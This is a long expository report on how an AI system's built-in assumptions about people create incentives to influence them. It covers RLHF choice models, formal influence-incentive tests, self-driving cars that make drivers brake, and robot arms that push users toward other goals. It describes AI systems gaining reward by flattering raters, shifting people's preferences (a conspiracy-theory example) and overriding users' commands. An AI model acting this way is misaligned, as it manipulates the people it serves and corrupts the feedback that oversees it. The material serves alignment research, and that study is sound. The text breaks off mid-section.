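# How an AI's assumptions about people create or remove its incentive to influence them

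## What a human model is and when it makes influence pay

A human model is the set of assumptions that an AI system makes about the people it learns from or plans around. Engineers sometimes write these assumptions down, as when a self-driving car's planner contains an equation for how other drivers respond to it. Often the assumptions are only implicit in how engineers compute the system's score. In both cases, they help determine whether the system can score higher by changing what people do, believe or want. Such a change counts as influence if it would not have happened without the system. Influence can happen without any designer intending it, which is one reason the subject matters in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act according to human preferences.

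### Policies, rewards and horizons

Many of these systems are trained by reinforcement learning, which is a form of trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the idea with a thermostat that has to keep a room near 70°F. At each step, the thermostat reads the temperature and turns a heater on or off. Its policy is the rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as "on below 70, otherwise off". Its reward function scores outcomes, giving one point for every step at which the room is within two degrees of the target and zero otherwise. Early in training, the heater goes on and off at random. Over many runs, training shifts the policy toward whatever collects more points. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total, so more than one policy can be optimal.

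The horizon is the number of steps over which a system adds up its reward. If the heater needs three steps to warm a cold room, a thermostat that counts only one step of reward gets no extra reward for switching it on. Researchers call a system with a one-step horizon myopic.

No person appears in this example. But if the designers replace the thermometer with a button that an occupant presses whenever the room feels comfortable, and award one point per press, every point depends on a person. The designers are then making assumptions about that person, whether or not they have thought about them.

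### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Chatbots get part of their reward from people in much this way, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Engineers start with a language model that can follow instructions. They collect comparisons in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. They use these comparisons to train a reward model, usually a second language model adapted to output a single number, to score chosen answers above rejected ones. During reinforcement learning, the chatbot generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from its starting point, because the reward model only approximates what people want and optimizing too hard against it exploits its errors.

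RLHF usually has a horizon of one step. Lambert explains that an episode is one prompt and one answer, and that the answer does not determine the next prompt, though engineers can also set up longer conversations. RLHF is now one of several training stages. A newer stage rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems, so the score does not depend on human opinion. RLHF is still the main method for training style and preferences that are hard to put into rules.

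### Five assumptions about people

**How wants turn into choices.** Does the occupant press the button whenever the room is comfortable, or only mostly, or out of habit? The part of a human model that answers this is the choice model. The standard one assumes that people are Boltzmann-rational: they choose better options more often, but make errors, and the errors grow more likely as the options get closer in value. For two options the formula is

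P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(value A − value B)))

where b measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose answer A is worth 2 and answer B is worth 1. With b = 1, the person picks A about 73 percent of the time. With b = 5 that rises to 99.3 percent, and with b = 0 the choice is a coin flip. In RLHF the same formula goes by the name of the Bradley-Terry model.

Reward learning uses the formula in reverse to infer values from choices. If raters pick A 73 percent of the time and b is 1, the inferred gap in value is 1. If a few flattering sentences raise A's share to 95 percent without improving the answer, the inferred gap rises to about 2.9. The formula doesn't distinguish the effect of flattery from the effect of quality, so the reward model assigns flattering answers a higher value, and a policy trained on it can get more reward by flattering.

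The formula is now used well beyond pairwise comparisons. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed how to treat many kinds of feedback as a Boltzmann-rational choice from a set of options, even when nobody shows the person those options. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, grant that the formula is convenient but argue for looking at alternatives, since other models of noisy choice are just as plausible. Standard practice also uses one fixed noise level, b, for all the feedback. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes changing b so that comparisons likely to reflect a bias count for less.

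**What the person sees and believes.** The occupant may judge comfort partly by the number on the thermostat's display, so a thermostat that controls the display can earn points by showing 70 in a cold room. A belief model is the part of a human model that describes what people conclude from what they see. Most reward learning methods have no belief model. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) note in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that these methods generally assume a Boltzmann-rational person with full information, although people giving feedback rarely have it. Raters also have limited attention, so *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) separates the verdict a rater would reach after taking in everything relevant from the label the rater actually gives. A learner that treats the label as that verdict will reward whatever looks good at a glance.

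**Whether preferences can change.** Over a winter, the occupant may get used to 64 degrees. If the thermostat loses points for burning fuel and has a long horizon, it could score higher overall by keeping the house at 64 and going without presses for a few weeks until the occupant adapts. The way preferences change over time, and in response to the system, is called preference dynamics.

The effect of assuming fixed preferences depends on where the assumption is made. A planner that simulates a person whose preferences never change cannot find a plan that works by changing them. But if engineers assume fixed preferences in the design and then collect the reward from real people, whose preferences do change, policies that shift people toward preferences that are easier to satisfy score higher. Training can find these policies even though nobody included preference change in the design.

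**Whether the person reacts.** The occupant might open a window or put on a sweater without any change in what they find comfortable. If a planner predicts people's actions in advance and treats the prediction as fixed, its plans can't count on a response. Once it predicts how people will respond to its own actions, it can use those responses.

**Whose judgement scores the outcome.** The occupant asked for 70 in October but is content with 64 in March, so the score depends on which judgement is used. It could come from the person at each moment, from the person as they were at the start, or from the person looking back at the end. Carroll and colleagues compare these and five other options. RLHF resembles the last of the three, since raters judge an answer after reading it, when it has already had any effect on them.

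### Human models that nobody wrote down

A recommender system that picks posts for a social media feed might be rewarded for the total number of clicks over many sessions. Its code may contain no description of a person, but the way its reward is produced still implies a position on each assumption. The same is true of ordinary RLHF.

| Assumption | RLHF with one-step comparisons | Recommender trained on total clicks |
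|---|---|---|
| Wants and choices | Better answers win more often, by the Boltzmann formula | A click is a gain, whatever prompted it |
| Sight and belief | The rater knows everything relevant about both answers | The user knows what they are clicking on |
| Changing preferences | One fixed reward model stands for the rater | Tastes may drift, and the reward counts clicks from new tastes like any others |
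| Reaction | The answer has no effect on the next prompt | Later clicks depend on earlier posts |
| Judge | The rater, after reading | The user, at the moment of each click |

Carroll and colleagues point out that users' changing tastes are part of the environment that produces a recommender's clicks. A system that gets good at collecting clicks therefore has to learn, at least implicitly, how tastes respond to posts.

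Researchers call a human model misspecified when it doesn't match real behavior, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reviews work on the consequences. Only some of these mismatches give an AI an incentive to influence people. A rater who gets tired and clicks at random adds noise that no answer can exploit, but a chatbot can get better ratings from someone who trusts a confident tone by sounding confident.

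### Two tests for an influence incentive

An objective creates an influence incentive when every policy that maximizes it influences the person. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with an inaction policy, under which the system does nothing. They describe a person at each step by a "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates things. The person's natural evolution is the probability distribution over sequences of these states under inaction. A policy influences the person if it produces a different distribution. The same comparison can be applied to people's behavior, though almost any useful system changes what people do.

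Their main example is a man named Bob, whom a system can either leave alone or expose to conspiracy theories. In his natural state, Bob rates being left alone at 10 and exposure at −100. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates further exposure at 100 and being left alone at −100. The system's reward at each step is Bob's rating at that step. Over one step, leaving him alone earns 10 and exposing him earns −100. Over two steps, the totals are 20 and 0. Over three, they are 30 and 100, and exposure earns more at every longer horizon too. The objective therefore creates an incentive to influence Bob at a horizon of three steps but not two, although Bob is the same in both cases.

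Changing who does the scoring has an equally large effect. If Bob's initial self scores every step, each exposure lowers the total score by 100 with no later gain to offset it, so the best policy leaves him alone at any horizon.

The weakness of this inaction test is its baseline, because it is hard to say what counts as inaction for a recommender. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues use ordinary news as the baseline, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary.

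The other test needs a diagram but no numbers. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows connect the system's decision, the things it can affect and its reward. In their recommender example, one arrow runs from the choice of posts to the user's opinions, and another from those opinions to clicks. They say there is an "instrumental control incentive" on the user's opinions if, under every optimal policy, some choice of post would change the expected reward solely through its effect on those opinions. They prove that a diagram allows for such an incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through the user's opinions to the reward. Without that path, the system has no incentive of this kind, whatever the numbers. A path means that some set of numbers would produce the incentive, though the actual numbers may not.

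The path test's result for human feedback is discouraging at first. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, in a post on causal models of feedback, observe that people have to see a system's behavior before they can evaluate it, and that seeing it can affect them. A path therefore runs from the behavior through the person to the feedback, even in a one-step interaction. A short horizon prevents influence that takes many steps, but it doesn't remove this path.

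The inaction test and the path test can disagree. Carroll and colleagues imagine an objective that rewards only randomness in the system's choices. If the system were a music player, every optimal policy would shuffle, and a listener who would have gone on liking only jazz had the player stayed silent would hear a bit of everything and pick up new tastes. The objective creates an influence incentive by the inaction test, since every optimal policy changes the listener, but not by the path test, because no arrow runs from the listener to the reward. The disagreement is deliberate: Everitt and colleagues exclude such side effects, while Carroll and colleagues count them because the person has changed even if the change was accidental.

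The diagram and the inaction test can also disagree in the opposite direction, when policies tie. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a recommender that earns a point if the user watches. The user likes either comedy or drama, and the recommender has data on which. It can also show an addictive item that anyone will watch. Suppose this item works by getting the user hooked. Then the diagram has a path from the item through the user's state to the point, so it allows for an incentive to hook people. But showing users what they already like earns just as much. If that leaves their tastes as they would have been anyway, not every optimal policy influences them, and the inaction test is negative. The tie holds only if the recommender always judges the user's taste correctly. If it were wrong one time in ten, showing users what it thinks they like would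 earn 0.9 on average, against 1 for the addictive item, and there would be an incentive to influence them.

### Incentive, ability, intention and harm

The objective and the setting determine whether a system has an incentive to influence people, but the system may never act on that incentive. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) lists ordinary reasons why, including too little data, too little training, a model that is too small, or a training run that settles on a mediocre policy. The incentive also depends on the system's ability. If people are hard to influence, the effort may outweigh the gain, whereas a system that can influence them easily will often benefit from doing so. Manipulation can also occur without an incentive. A language model that imitates internet text will pick up manipulative phrasing from it, which is why the paper considers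 the whole training setup and not only the objective.

Intention concerns the reason for a particular action. Ward and colleagues propose that an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. For example, a man burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys a neighbor's car. He intended to get the money, because he would have had no reason to light the fire if the money had been certain. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still have lit the fire if the car had been going to be destroyed anyway.

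Ward and colleagues tried a behavioral version of this on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. The change suggests that GPT-4 gave its first answer in order to get an ambulance there. The method can also give the wrong result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused once the user claimed to know already how to make it. It seems likelier that this claim made the request look dangerous than that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, as the method implies.

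Whether influence is harmful is a separate question. One definition that Carroll, Chan and colleagues discuss counts an action as harmful if the person would have been better off, on balance, without it. Much influence is harmless by that definition, and influencing people is most of what a tutor or therapy chatbot is for. Calculating an AI's incentive to influence someone also can't determine whether the influence is harmful. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare Bob with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch while an AI trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. When she is tired, she wants to be left alone, but when she is energized, she wants the AI to nudge her even on her tired days. Her ratings are numerically identical to Bob's, so the inaction test gives the same answer for both, yet many people who object to what happens to Bob would hesitate to object in Diana's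 case.

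## A self-driving car that expects other drivers to react

A self-driving car that needs to change lanes has to predict what the driver in the next lane will do. Traditionally, planners have treated that driver as a moving obstacle. They forecast the other vehicle's path, often by assuming it will hold its speed, and keep the car out of its way. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) replaced the forecast with a model of a driver who reacts to the car. This shows that changing the human model can create an incentive to influence people even when the reward stays the same.

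### One reward, two driver models

Let x stand for the current positions and speeds of both vehicles, u_R for the car's planned steering and acceleration over the next few steps, and u_H for the driver's. The car's total reward over those steps is R_R(x, u_R, u_H). Suppose it favors reaching the left lane quickly and penalizes collisions. With the obstacle model, the planner makes one forecast of the driver's actions, û_H, and solves

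u_R* = argmax over u_R of R_R(x, u_R, û_H)

This means choosing the plan with the highest reward, given that the driver will do û_H whatever the car does. Sadigh and colleagues' planner solves two problems, one inside the other:

u_H*(x, u_R) = argmax over u_H of R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

u_R* = argmax over u_R of R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R))

R_H is the driver's reward function. The planner works out the driver's best response to each plan it considers, then scores the plan assuming the driver will respond that way.

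In an invented example, merging ahead of the driver is worth 10 points to the car, merging behind is worth 6, and a crash subtracts 100. The gap ahead is too small unless the driver brakes. Under the obstacle model, the driver holds speed, so merging ahead would cause a crash and total −90, and the car merges behind. In the best-response model, the driver also loses 100 points in a crash but only 2 by braking. The planner therefore predicts that the driver will brake, which makes merging ahead worth the full 10. Sadigh and colleagues show the same contrast, with the car merging behind a driver it models as an obstacle and ahead of one it models as responsive.

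In the example, merging ahead is the only optimal plan under the best-response model, and it makes the driver brake. The driver would not have braked if the car had stayed in its lane, so the best-response model creates an influence incentive, unlike the obstacle model.

The planner searches for good plans by making small adjustments, and the formula for the effect of an adjustment shows where the incentive comes from:

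dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H)(∂u_H*/∂u_R)

The first term is the direct effect of the car's movement on its reward. The second is the effect through the driver, which is how much the driver's actions affect that reward multiplied by how much the car's plan changes those actions. In the obstacle model, the plan doesn't change the driver's actions, so the second term is zero. This term is the numerical counterpart of what the path test is used to find in a diagram.

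This reward has no term for the driver's speed, and the car has no goal of slowing anyone down. Ward and colleagues' test of intention supports this reading. Merging ahead would still have been the best plan if the driver had been certain to brake anyway, so the car relied on the braking but did not cut in to cause it.

### Learning how a driver responds

To get R_H, Sadigh and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from someone's behavior. They recorded one person driving in a simulator among autonomous cars that followed fixed routes. The inferred function depends on distance from the road's edges, distance from the middle of the lane, speed, heading and closeness to other cars. For this step they assumed a Boltzmann-rational driver, who sometimes makes errors, but for planning they assumed the driver always chooses the best response.

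They also assumed that the driver can predict the car's actions a short time ahead and takes them as given, without trying to influence the car in turn. Game theorists call this a leader-follower or Stackelberg game. A full game, in which each side reasons about the other's reasoning, would take too long to solve on the road, and the researchers doubted that people do anything like that in everyday driving. The car carries out only the first step of each plan before planning again, so it can correct for a driver who doesn't respond as predicted.

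### Cutting in, blocking lanes and backing up

The researchers then gave the car rewards that depended directly on the driver's behavior. When they added a penalty for the driver's speed, the car moved in front of the driver and slowed them down. When they rewarded it for the driver being farther to the left or right, it straddled two lanes so that the driver moved into the third. When they rewarded it for letting the driver go first at a four-way stop, it backed up slightly. Nobody had programmed these maneuvers as signals. The driver model penalizes closeness to other cars, so backing away presumably makes going ahead more attractive. Anca Dragan, one of the researchers, pointed out in Nextgov's *These Robots Act Differently When You're Around* (2016) that the car would not back up on the highway, although it used the same model of human behavior there.

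These extra rewards would have had no effect with an obstacle model. Its forecast of the driver is the same for every plan, so a penalty for the driver's speed would lower every plan's score by the same amount.

To find out whether real people respond as the model predicts, Sadigh and colleagues recruited ten licensed drivers, each with at least two years' experience, to drive in a simple two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In the control condition, the car's reward covered only its own speed and safety. In the experimental condition, the researchers added the term for the driver's behavior. The differences were large:

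| Added reward | What drivers did, compared with control | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| Driver goes slowly | Drove more slowly | F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001 |
| Driver moves left, or right | Moved further in the rewarded direction | F(2, 227) = 55.58, p < 0.0001 |
| Driver crosses first | Crossed first more often | χ²(1, 129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001 |

Real drivers slowed down less neatly than a simulated driver who matched the model perfectly, but they moved in the predicted direction. The study shows that a rough model learned from one person was accurate enough to steer ten others over short encounters. It is weaker evidence that a car would influence people without being rewarded for it, because both conditions used the best-response model and only the reward differed. In the experimental condition, the car was rewarded for changing what people did. The case that the human model alone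 creates an incentive to influence people rests on the merging comparison and the mathematics behind it.

### What the obstacle model costs

Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, describe the obstacle model as physically safe but say that it makes cars defensive and hard for others to read. A car that plans this way never edges toward a lane to see whether someone will make room. Waymo once reported that one of its cars got stuck at an intersection because drivers on the other road kept rolling forward without fully stopping, which the car interpreted as a sign that they wanted to go first. Human drivers solve such problems by influencing each other. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* notes that when a person changing lanes starts nudging into the new lane, the cars there slow down.

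The obstacle model doesn't prevent the car from influencing drivers either. In a driving-simulator study, *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026) found that people drove significantly differently depending on whether an autonomous car yielded, refused to yield or responded to them. Drivers may learn to push in front of a car that always gives way. The car's planner has no incentive to cause that change, but it can't predict or avoid it.

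### When drivers get used to the tactic

The best-response model is limited too, because it assumes that the driver reacts to the car's current plan in the same way every time, but a commuter who meets the same kind of car every morning will learn what it does. Leader-follower models are still in use. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025) uses one with changing roles to shape drivers' intentions at a simulated intersection.

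In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly this happens. Each participant met an autonomous car 36 times, 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The car treated every meeting as a new leader-follower game. Its reward penalized collisions and the human's speed, so slowing people down was an explicit goal. Ten people drove in person with a wheel and pedals. Another 45 took part online, watching the start of each encounter and then choosing whether to yield or try to pass.

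The car's influence faded with repeated encounters. Online participants passed it significantly more often in their final encounters than in their first, except at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded to begin with. The in-person drivers got significantly further along the road by the end in all three settings. The researchers had asked them to practice without autonomous cars until they consistently reached expert-level scores, so their progress is less likely to reflect greater skill with the simulator.

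A fixed response model can't represent a driver who learns from earlier merges. It predicts braking at the twelfth merge just as it did at the first, even if the driver has learned to speed up and close the gap. The car then cuts in when the driver may not brake, so the modeling error can cause collisions as well as failed influence.

Sagheb and colleagues' alternative gives the driver two hidden variables. One, z, is the driver's current strategy, such as driving defensively. The other, φ, is the set of rules by which the driver changes strategy, such as "slow down if the car merges". Writing s for the physical situation and a_R and a_H for the car's and the driver's actions, the model is

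a_H = π_H(s, z)

next z = g_s(s, a_R, a_H, z, φ)

next φ = g_l(s, a_R, a_H, φ)

The strategy z determines what the driver does now. The car's behavior changes z through g_s and, more slowly, changes the rules φ through g_l. Earlier methods left out the third line or held φ constant. The car can't observe z or φ, so it keeps a probability distribution over both and updates it as it watches the driver. In related work, a robot estimates how readily a particular person adapts.

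This model lets the car gain more by influencing people. If the planning horizon is long enough, the planner scores a merge partly by how it will affect the driver's reactions in later encounters. The best plan may be to hold back today because a driver who has seen too many merges will stop yielding.

Sagheb and colleagues define influence more narrowly than this report does. They call a robot's policy influential only if it changes the person's behavior and earns the robot more reward than its initial policy. An overcautious car that makes other drivers aggressive, to its own disadvantage, would not count as influential.

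### Keeping people guessing

The researchers first tried the two-level model on a simulated driver. This driver became more assertive if the car had merged in front in more than three of the last six encounters, and backed down after a crash. Over 100 encounters, the car with the two-level model held the driver back more and had fewer collisions than the leader-follower car. This was a favorable test because the planner's model already included the two roles the simulated driver switched between.

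Their experiment with a drone is closer to the case of a machine with no goal of influencing anyone. Eleven people walked back and forth across a room to build a tower of blocks while a drone repeatedly crossed their path. The drone's task reward covered only its forward speed and collisions. The leader-follower drone always gave way when a person came within a certain distance. For the other drone, the researchers approximated the two-level model by adding a bonus for keeping the person uncertain about what the drone was optimizing. In practice, this drone switched at random between giving way early and late. Over 25 encounters with each drone, the leader-follower drone spent significantly more time reversing to let people through.

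The drone had no reward for making people wait, but it could cross faster when they did, and keeping them uncertain helped get them to wait. The designers had written the bonus for uncertainty into the planner's objective, so the planner did not arrive at that tactic on its own.

In the last study, 20 people drove a simulated car alongside three versions of the autonomous car, meeting each version 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. The autonomous car's reward again penalized the human's speed. The version with the two-level model slowed drivers significantly more than the leader-follower version in both settings. It also slowed them more than a leader-follower car with random noise added to its movements, so adding noise was not enough to preserve the influence. Participants rated the two-level car as the hardest to predict and said they had to change their own driving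 more because of it. It caused fewer collisions than the others at the intersection, but about as many as the noisy car on the highway.

Some of the same researchers have since measured how drivers respond to this unpredictability. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, had 30 people drive in a simulator against three versions of a merging car, 20 times each. One version was predictable and accommodating, one kept drivers uncertain, and one switched between these two modes. Drivers increasingly exploited the predictable car and got further along the road as the encounters went on. The unpredictable car prevented this, but drivers gave it median ratings of 2 out of 7 for both trust and comfort, compared with 5 for the predictable car on both measures.

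The switching car became unpredictable when fewer than 60 percent of its recent merges had succeeded, or when it estimated that the driver expected it to yield. It held drivers back about as well as the car that was always unpredictable, and its median ratings were 3 for trust and 4 for comfort.

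## A robot arm that estimates how easily its user will change course

In shared autonomy, a person and a robot control the same machine, whereas a driver and an autonomous car control separate vehicles. One example is a robot arm that helps someone with limited use of their hands pick up a cup. The person steers the arm with a joystick, which moves in fewer directions than the arm does, so steering it without help is slow and tedious. The robot infers what the person is reaching for and adds movements of its own.

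Systems typically combine the two by linear blending, according to *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026). The rule is

u = a·u_robot + (1 − a)·u_human

where u_human is the person's command, u_robot is the movement the robot has planned, u is what the arm actually does, and a is the robot's share of control, between 0 and 1. Suppose the person pushes left at 2 centimeters per second while the robot plans to go right at 6. With a = 0.5 the arm moves right at 2 centimeters per second, and with a = 0 it goes left as commanded. Many systems raise a as they become more confident about the person's goal.

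### A robot that takes the user's goal as given

How the robot uses its share of control depends on what it assumes about the person's goal. The standard model comes from *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015). It assumes that the user wants one object from a known list, such as a canteen, a block or a cup, and that the user knows which one but the robot doesn't. The robot keeps a probability b(g) for each possible goal g and updates it with every joystick input. An input that would be efficient for reaching the cup raises the probability that the user wants the cup.

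To pick a movement v, the robot works out Q_g(v), the remaining cost of reaching goal g after that movement, for every goal. It then averages them by probability and looks for the movement with the lowest result:

Q(v) = Σ b(g) Q_g(v), summed over all goals g

If the cup and the canteen are both straight ahead, moving forward brings the arm closer to both, so the robot can help before it knows which one the user wants. With earlier methods, the robot waited until it could predict a single goal. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), Javdani, Admoni and colleagues report a later experiment in which a feeding robot using such a method took 29.4 seconds on average to become confident enough to help, and helped only 31 percent of the time. They also warn that blending two good plans can produce a terrible one. For example, if the person steers left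 around a vase and the robot steers right, averaging the two sends the arm into the vase.

In this model, the robot can't gain anything by changing the user's goal. A situation consists of the arm's position and the user's goal, and every movement changes the position but not the goal. Each Q_g measures the cost of reaching the goal the user already has. Suppose the user wants a distant cup and a canteen stands close by. A real user might settle for the canteen if the arm kept drifting toward it, but the planner scores the drift only as a longer trip to the cup.

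The robot could still have mistaken its own movements for evidence of the user's goal. Many prediction methods use only the arm's starting and current positions. If the robot has been helping, the current position is partly its own doing, so a robot using these methods could move the arm toward the cup and then count that movement as evidence that the user wanted the cup. Javdani and colleagues avoid this by counting only the user's inputs.

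A robot can still gain by influencing what people do on the way to a goal, even if it assumes the goal itself is fixed. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) also assume that a person keeps one goal throughout. Their robot steers people toward "critical decision points", where people with different goals would act differently. For example, someone making pancakes and someone making muffins both start by mixing batter, so the robot learns more once the recipes diverge. The robot's objective combines progress on the task with information about the goal. In both simulations and tests on real robots, it inferred goals earlier and more accurately than the methods it was compared with. The same technique helped a robot catch a human-controlled opponent sooner in hide-and-seek, where the person would rather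 not reveal a plan.

Hindsight optimization gives the robot no reason to steer people in order to learn their goals. It simplifies the calculation by assuming that the robot will know the user's goal at the next step, so the planner sees no benefit in gathering information about it. The robot therefore never opposes the user just to see how they react.

When ten people used this robot to pick up three objects, they were faster and used the joystick less than with blending. They still leaned toward blending, averaging 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight optimization), although the difference was not statistically significant. One user disliked the feeling that the robot had a mind of its own. The model wrongly assumes that people steer as if they had no help. Some users let the arm do most of the steering and only corrected it, while others fought it. So the robot changed how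 people steered without an incentive to.

### A user who might switch

Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, dropped the assumption that the user always chooses the best goal. A user may choose a grasp that will slip, or put a heavy item on top of a fragile one. Their robot ranks the possible goals itself and estimates whether the user would accept the one it ranks highest.

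The estimate relies on what they call a bounded-memory adaptation model. It assumes that people react only to the last few steps of an interaction. In the experiment one step was enough, since most people who switched did so in response to the robot's previous movement. At each step the user works out which goal the robot seems to be heading for, then adopts that goal with probability α or keeps their own with probability 1 − α. The number α is the user's adaptability. The chance that the user switches to the robot's goal is therefore

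P(switch) = α · P(user thinks the robot is heading for that goal)

The second factor matters because movements can be ambiguous. An arm that moves straight forward between two bottles could be going for either one. If α is 0.75 and the user thinks the two bottles are equally likely targets, the chance of a switch is only 0.375.

The robot can't observe the user's goal or α, so it estimates both from the user's joystick inputs. It assumes α is 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Suppose it starts by treating these five values as equally likely, so its average estimate is 0.5. It then moves unmistakably toward the right-hand bottle, but the user keeps steering left. A user with adaptability α would do this with probability 1 − α, so by Bayes' rule the five probabilities become 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and the average falls to 0.25. If the user had switched, the average would have risen to 0.75. Real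 joystick inputs are noisy, so the robot's estimates change more slowly than in this example.

The robot's reward was 11 for reaching the better bottle and 10 for reaching the other. It lost up to 0.32 at each step for seeming to pursue a different goal from the user's, a penalty meant to protect the user's trust. In shared autonomy, the user gives input through a joystick but only the robot's own actions move the arm, so without the penalty the best policy would ignore the user and take the better bottle every time. Other kinds of teamwork don't need the penalty. When a person and a robot carry a table together, for example, a stubborn person can stop the table from moving, so the robot has to compromise.

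Other research suggests that this drawback is real. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, a 2026 study with 12 participants, users complained that one assistance method "often resisted their inputs", and eight ranked it last.

### When insisting pays

An invented example shows how these quantities fit together. The efficient goal is worth 10 to the robot, the user's goal is worth 6, and one step of insisting costs 2. If the user refuses to switch, the robot gives way. Writing p for the chance that the user adapts, the two options are worth

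insist: 10p + 6(1 − p) − 2 = 4 + 4p

give way at once: 6

Insisting is worthwhile when p, the chance that it succeeds, is greater than one half. In general, p must exceed the ratio of the penalty for insisting to the difference in value between the two goals, and here that ratio is 2/4.

With the earlier estimates, the robot's average for α starts at 0.5, so it is indifferent. If the user refuses once, the average falls to 0.25 and the robot should give way. If the user switches once, the average rises to 0.75 and the robot should insist the next time they disagree. The robot has an influence incentive only above the threshold, where every optimal policy pushes the user toward the efficient goal. The rewards are the same above and below the threshold, as they were for the car that merged ahead only when it expected the other driver to brake.

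The robot has an incentive to influence an adaptable user only if its reward ranks the goals independently of what the user wants. If both goals were worth 10 and equally easy to reach, the robot would gain nothing from getting the user to switch. Nikolaidis and colleagues point out that setting α to 0 and giving both goals the same value makes their robot simply follow the user.

Setting α to 0, so that the robot assumes users never switch, would not be enough on its own, because the robot can still override users, which changes the result without changing what they want. In the paper's example, the reward for the better bottle is 1 higher than for the other. Three steps of disagreement subtract at most 0.96, so going to the better bottle against the user's wishes can still give a higher total reward if it takes no more than three steps (ignoring the planner's small discount on later rewards).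 Something similar happened in the paper's simulations, where some simulated users who never adapted began by moving straight forward. By the time the robot had identified them as stubborn, the arm was so close to the better goal that it kept going.

### Fifty-one people and two bottles

To test the robot on people, Nikolaidis and colleagues asked 51 participants to clear two bottles off a table. Each participant first said which bottle they wanted the robot to pick up first, and the researchers then made the other one the better goal. Participants did the task three times with one of three robots.

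| Robot's policy | Participants | Participants who switched goals | Team score | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the better goal | 18 | Not applicable, since the robot ignored them | Highest | Lowest |
| Estimates adaptability | 16 | 12 at least once, 9 in the final trial | Middle | 3.94 out of 5 |
| Follows the user | 17 | 2 | Lowest | Highest |

The differences in score were statistically significant. Participants trusted the robot that estimated adaptability significantly more than the one that ignored them (p = 0.010), and rated their collaboration with it higher (p = 0.017). They did not trust it significantly less than the robot that followed them, but groups of 16 and 17 people are too small to show that they trusted both equally.

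The experiment is good evidence that an arm's movements can change what people aim for. Three quarters of the participants switched at least once when the robot pushed back, compared with 2 out of 17 when it didn't. Only one of those who switched gave a reason unrelated to the robot. The researchers had warned both groups that the robot might not follow their inputs, so the warning alone doesn't explain the difference.

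The result is much weaker evidence that the guidance helped anyone. The bottles stood in symmetrical positions, and the researchers treated whichever one the participant had not chosen as the "better" one. This was meant to represent cases where one bottle is too heavy or hard to grasp, but here the higher team score meant only that more people ended up at the goal the researchers had picked.

Three trials are also too few to show much about long-term use. The model treats α as fixed during a task, so it can't represent someone who learns to ignore the robot, as drivers learned to get past the autonomous car in the study by Sagheb and colleagues. The same researchers also simulated an arm that tried to get people to choose the object closest to it. The arm succeeded significantly more often when its planner allowed for changes in how people respond.

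### Users who learn from the robot

A single number for adaptability leaves out why people change their minds. In Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, the user is a learner. The symbol θ stands for what the user currently believes or wants, which could be how the arm responds to commands, which goal to aim for, or how the arm should get there. It changes with experience:

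next θ = f(initial θ, everything the user has seen and done so far)

The researchers trained a neural network to infer the learning rule f from recordings of people, or simulated people, steering a robot, instead of assuming a particular rule. The planner then treats θ as part of the situation, alongside the arm's position, so a plan's score includes the later effects of what the user learns from it.

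The robot acts through the blending rule, with a = 0.5. The modeled user ignores what the robot might add when choosing a command. This fits someone who doesn't know how the robot is guiding them. The user then learns from the blended movement, including the robot's part of it.

Two simulations tested whether the robot would change what users want. In one, the user wants to put an object in one of three trays but hasn't noticed that only one has room. In the other, the user wants to reach for a cup in a straight line, although the arm is more likely to grasp it by moving above it first and then straight down. The robot was rewarded for doing the task well by its own standard and for interfering as little as possible, but not for changing the user.

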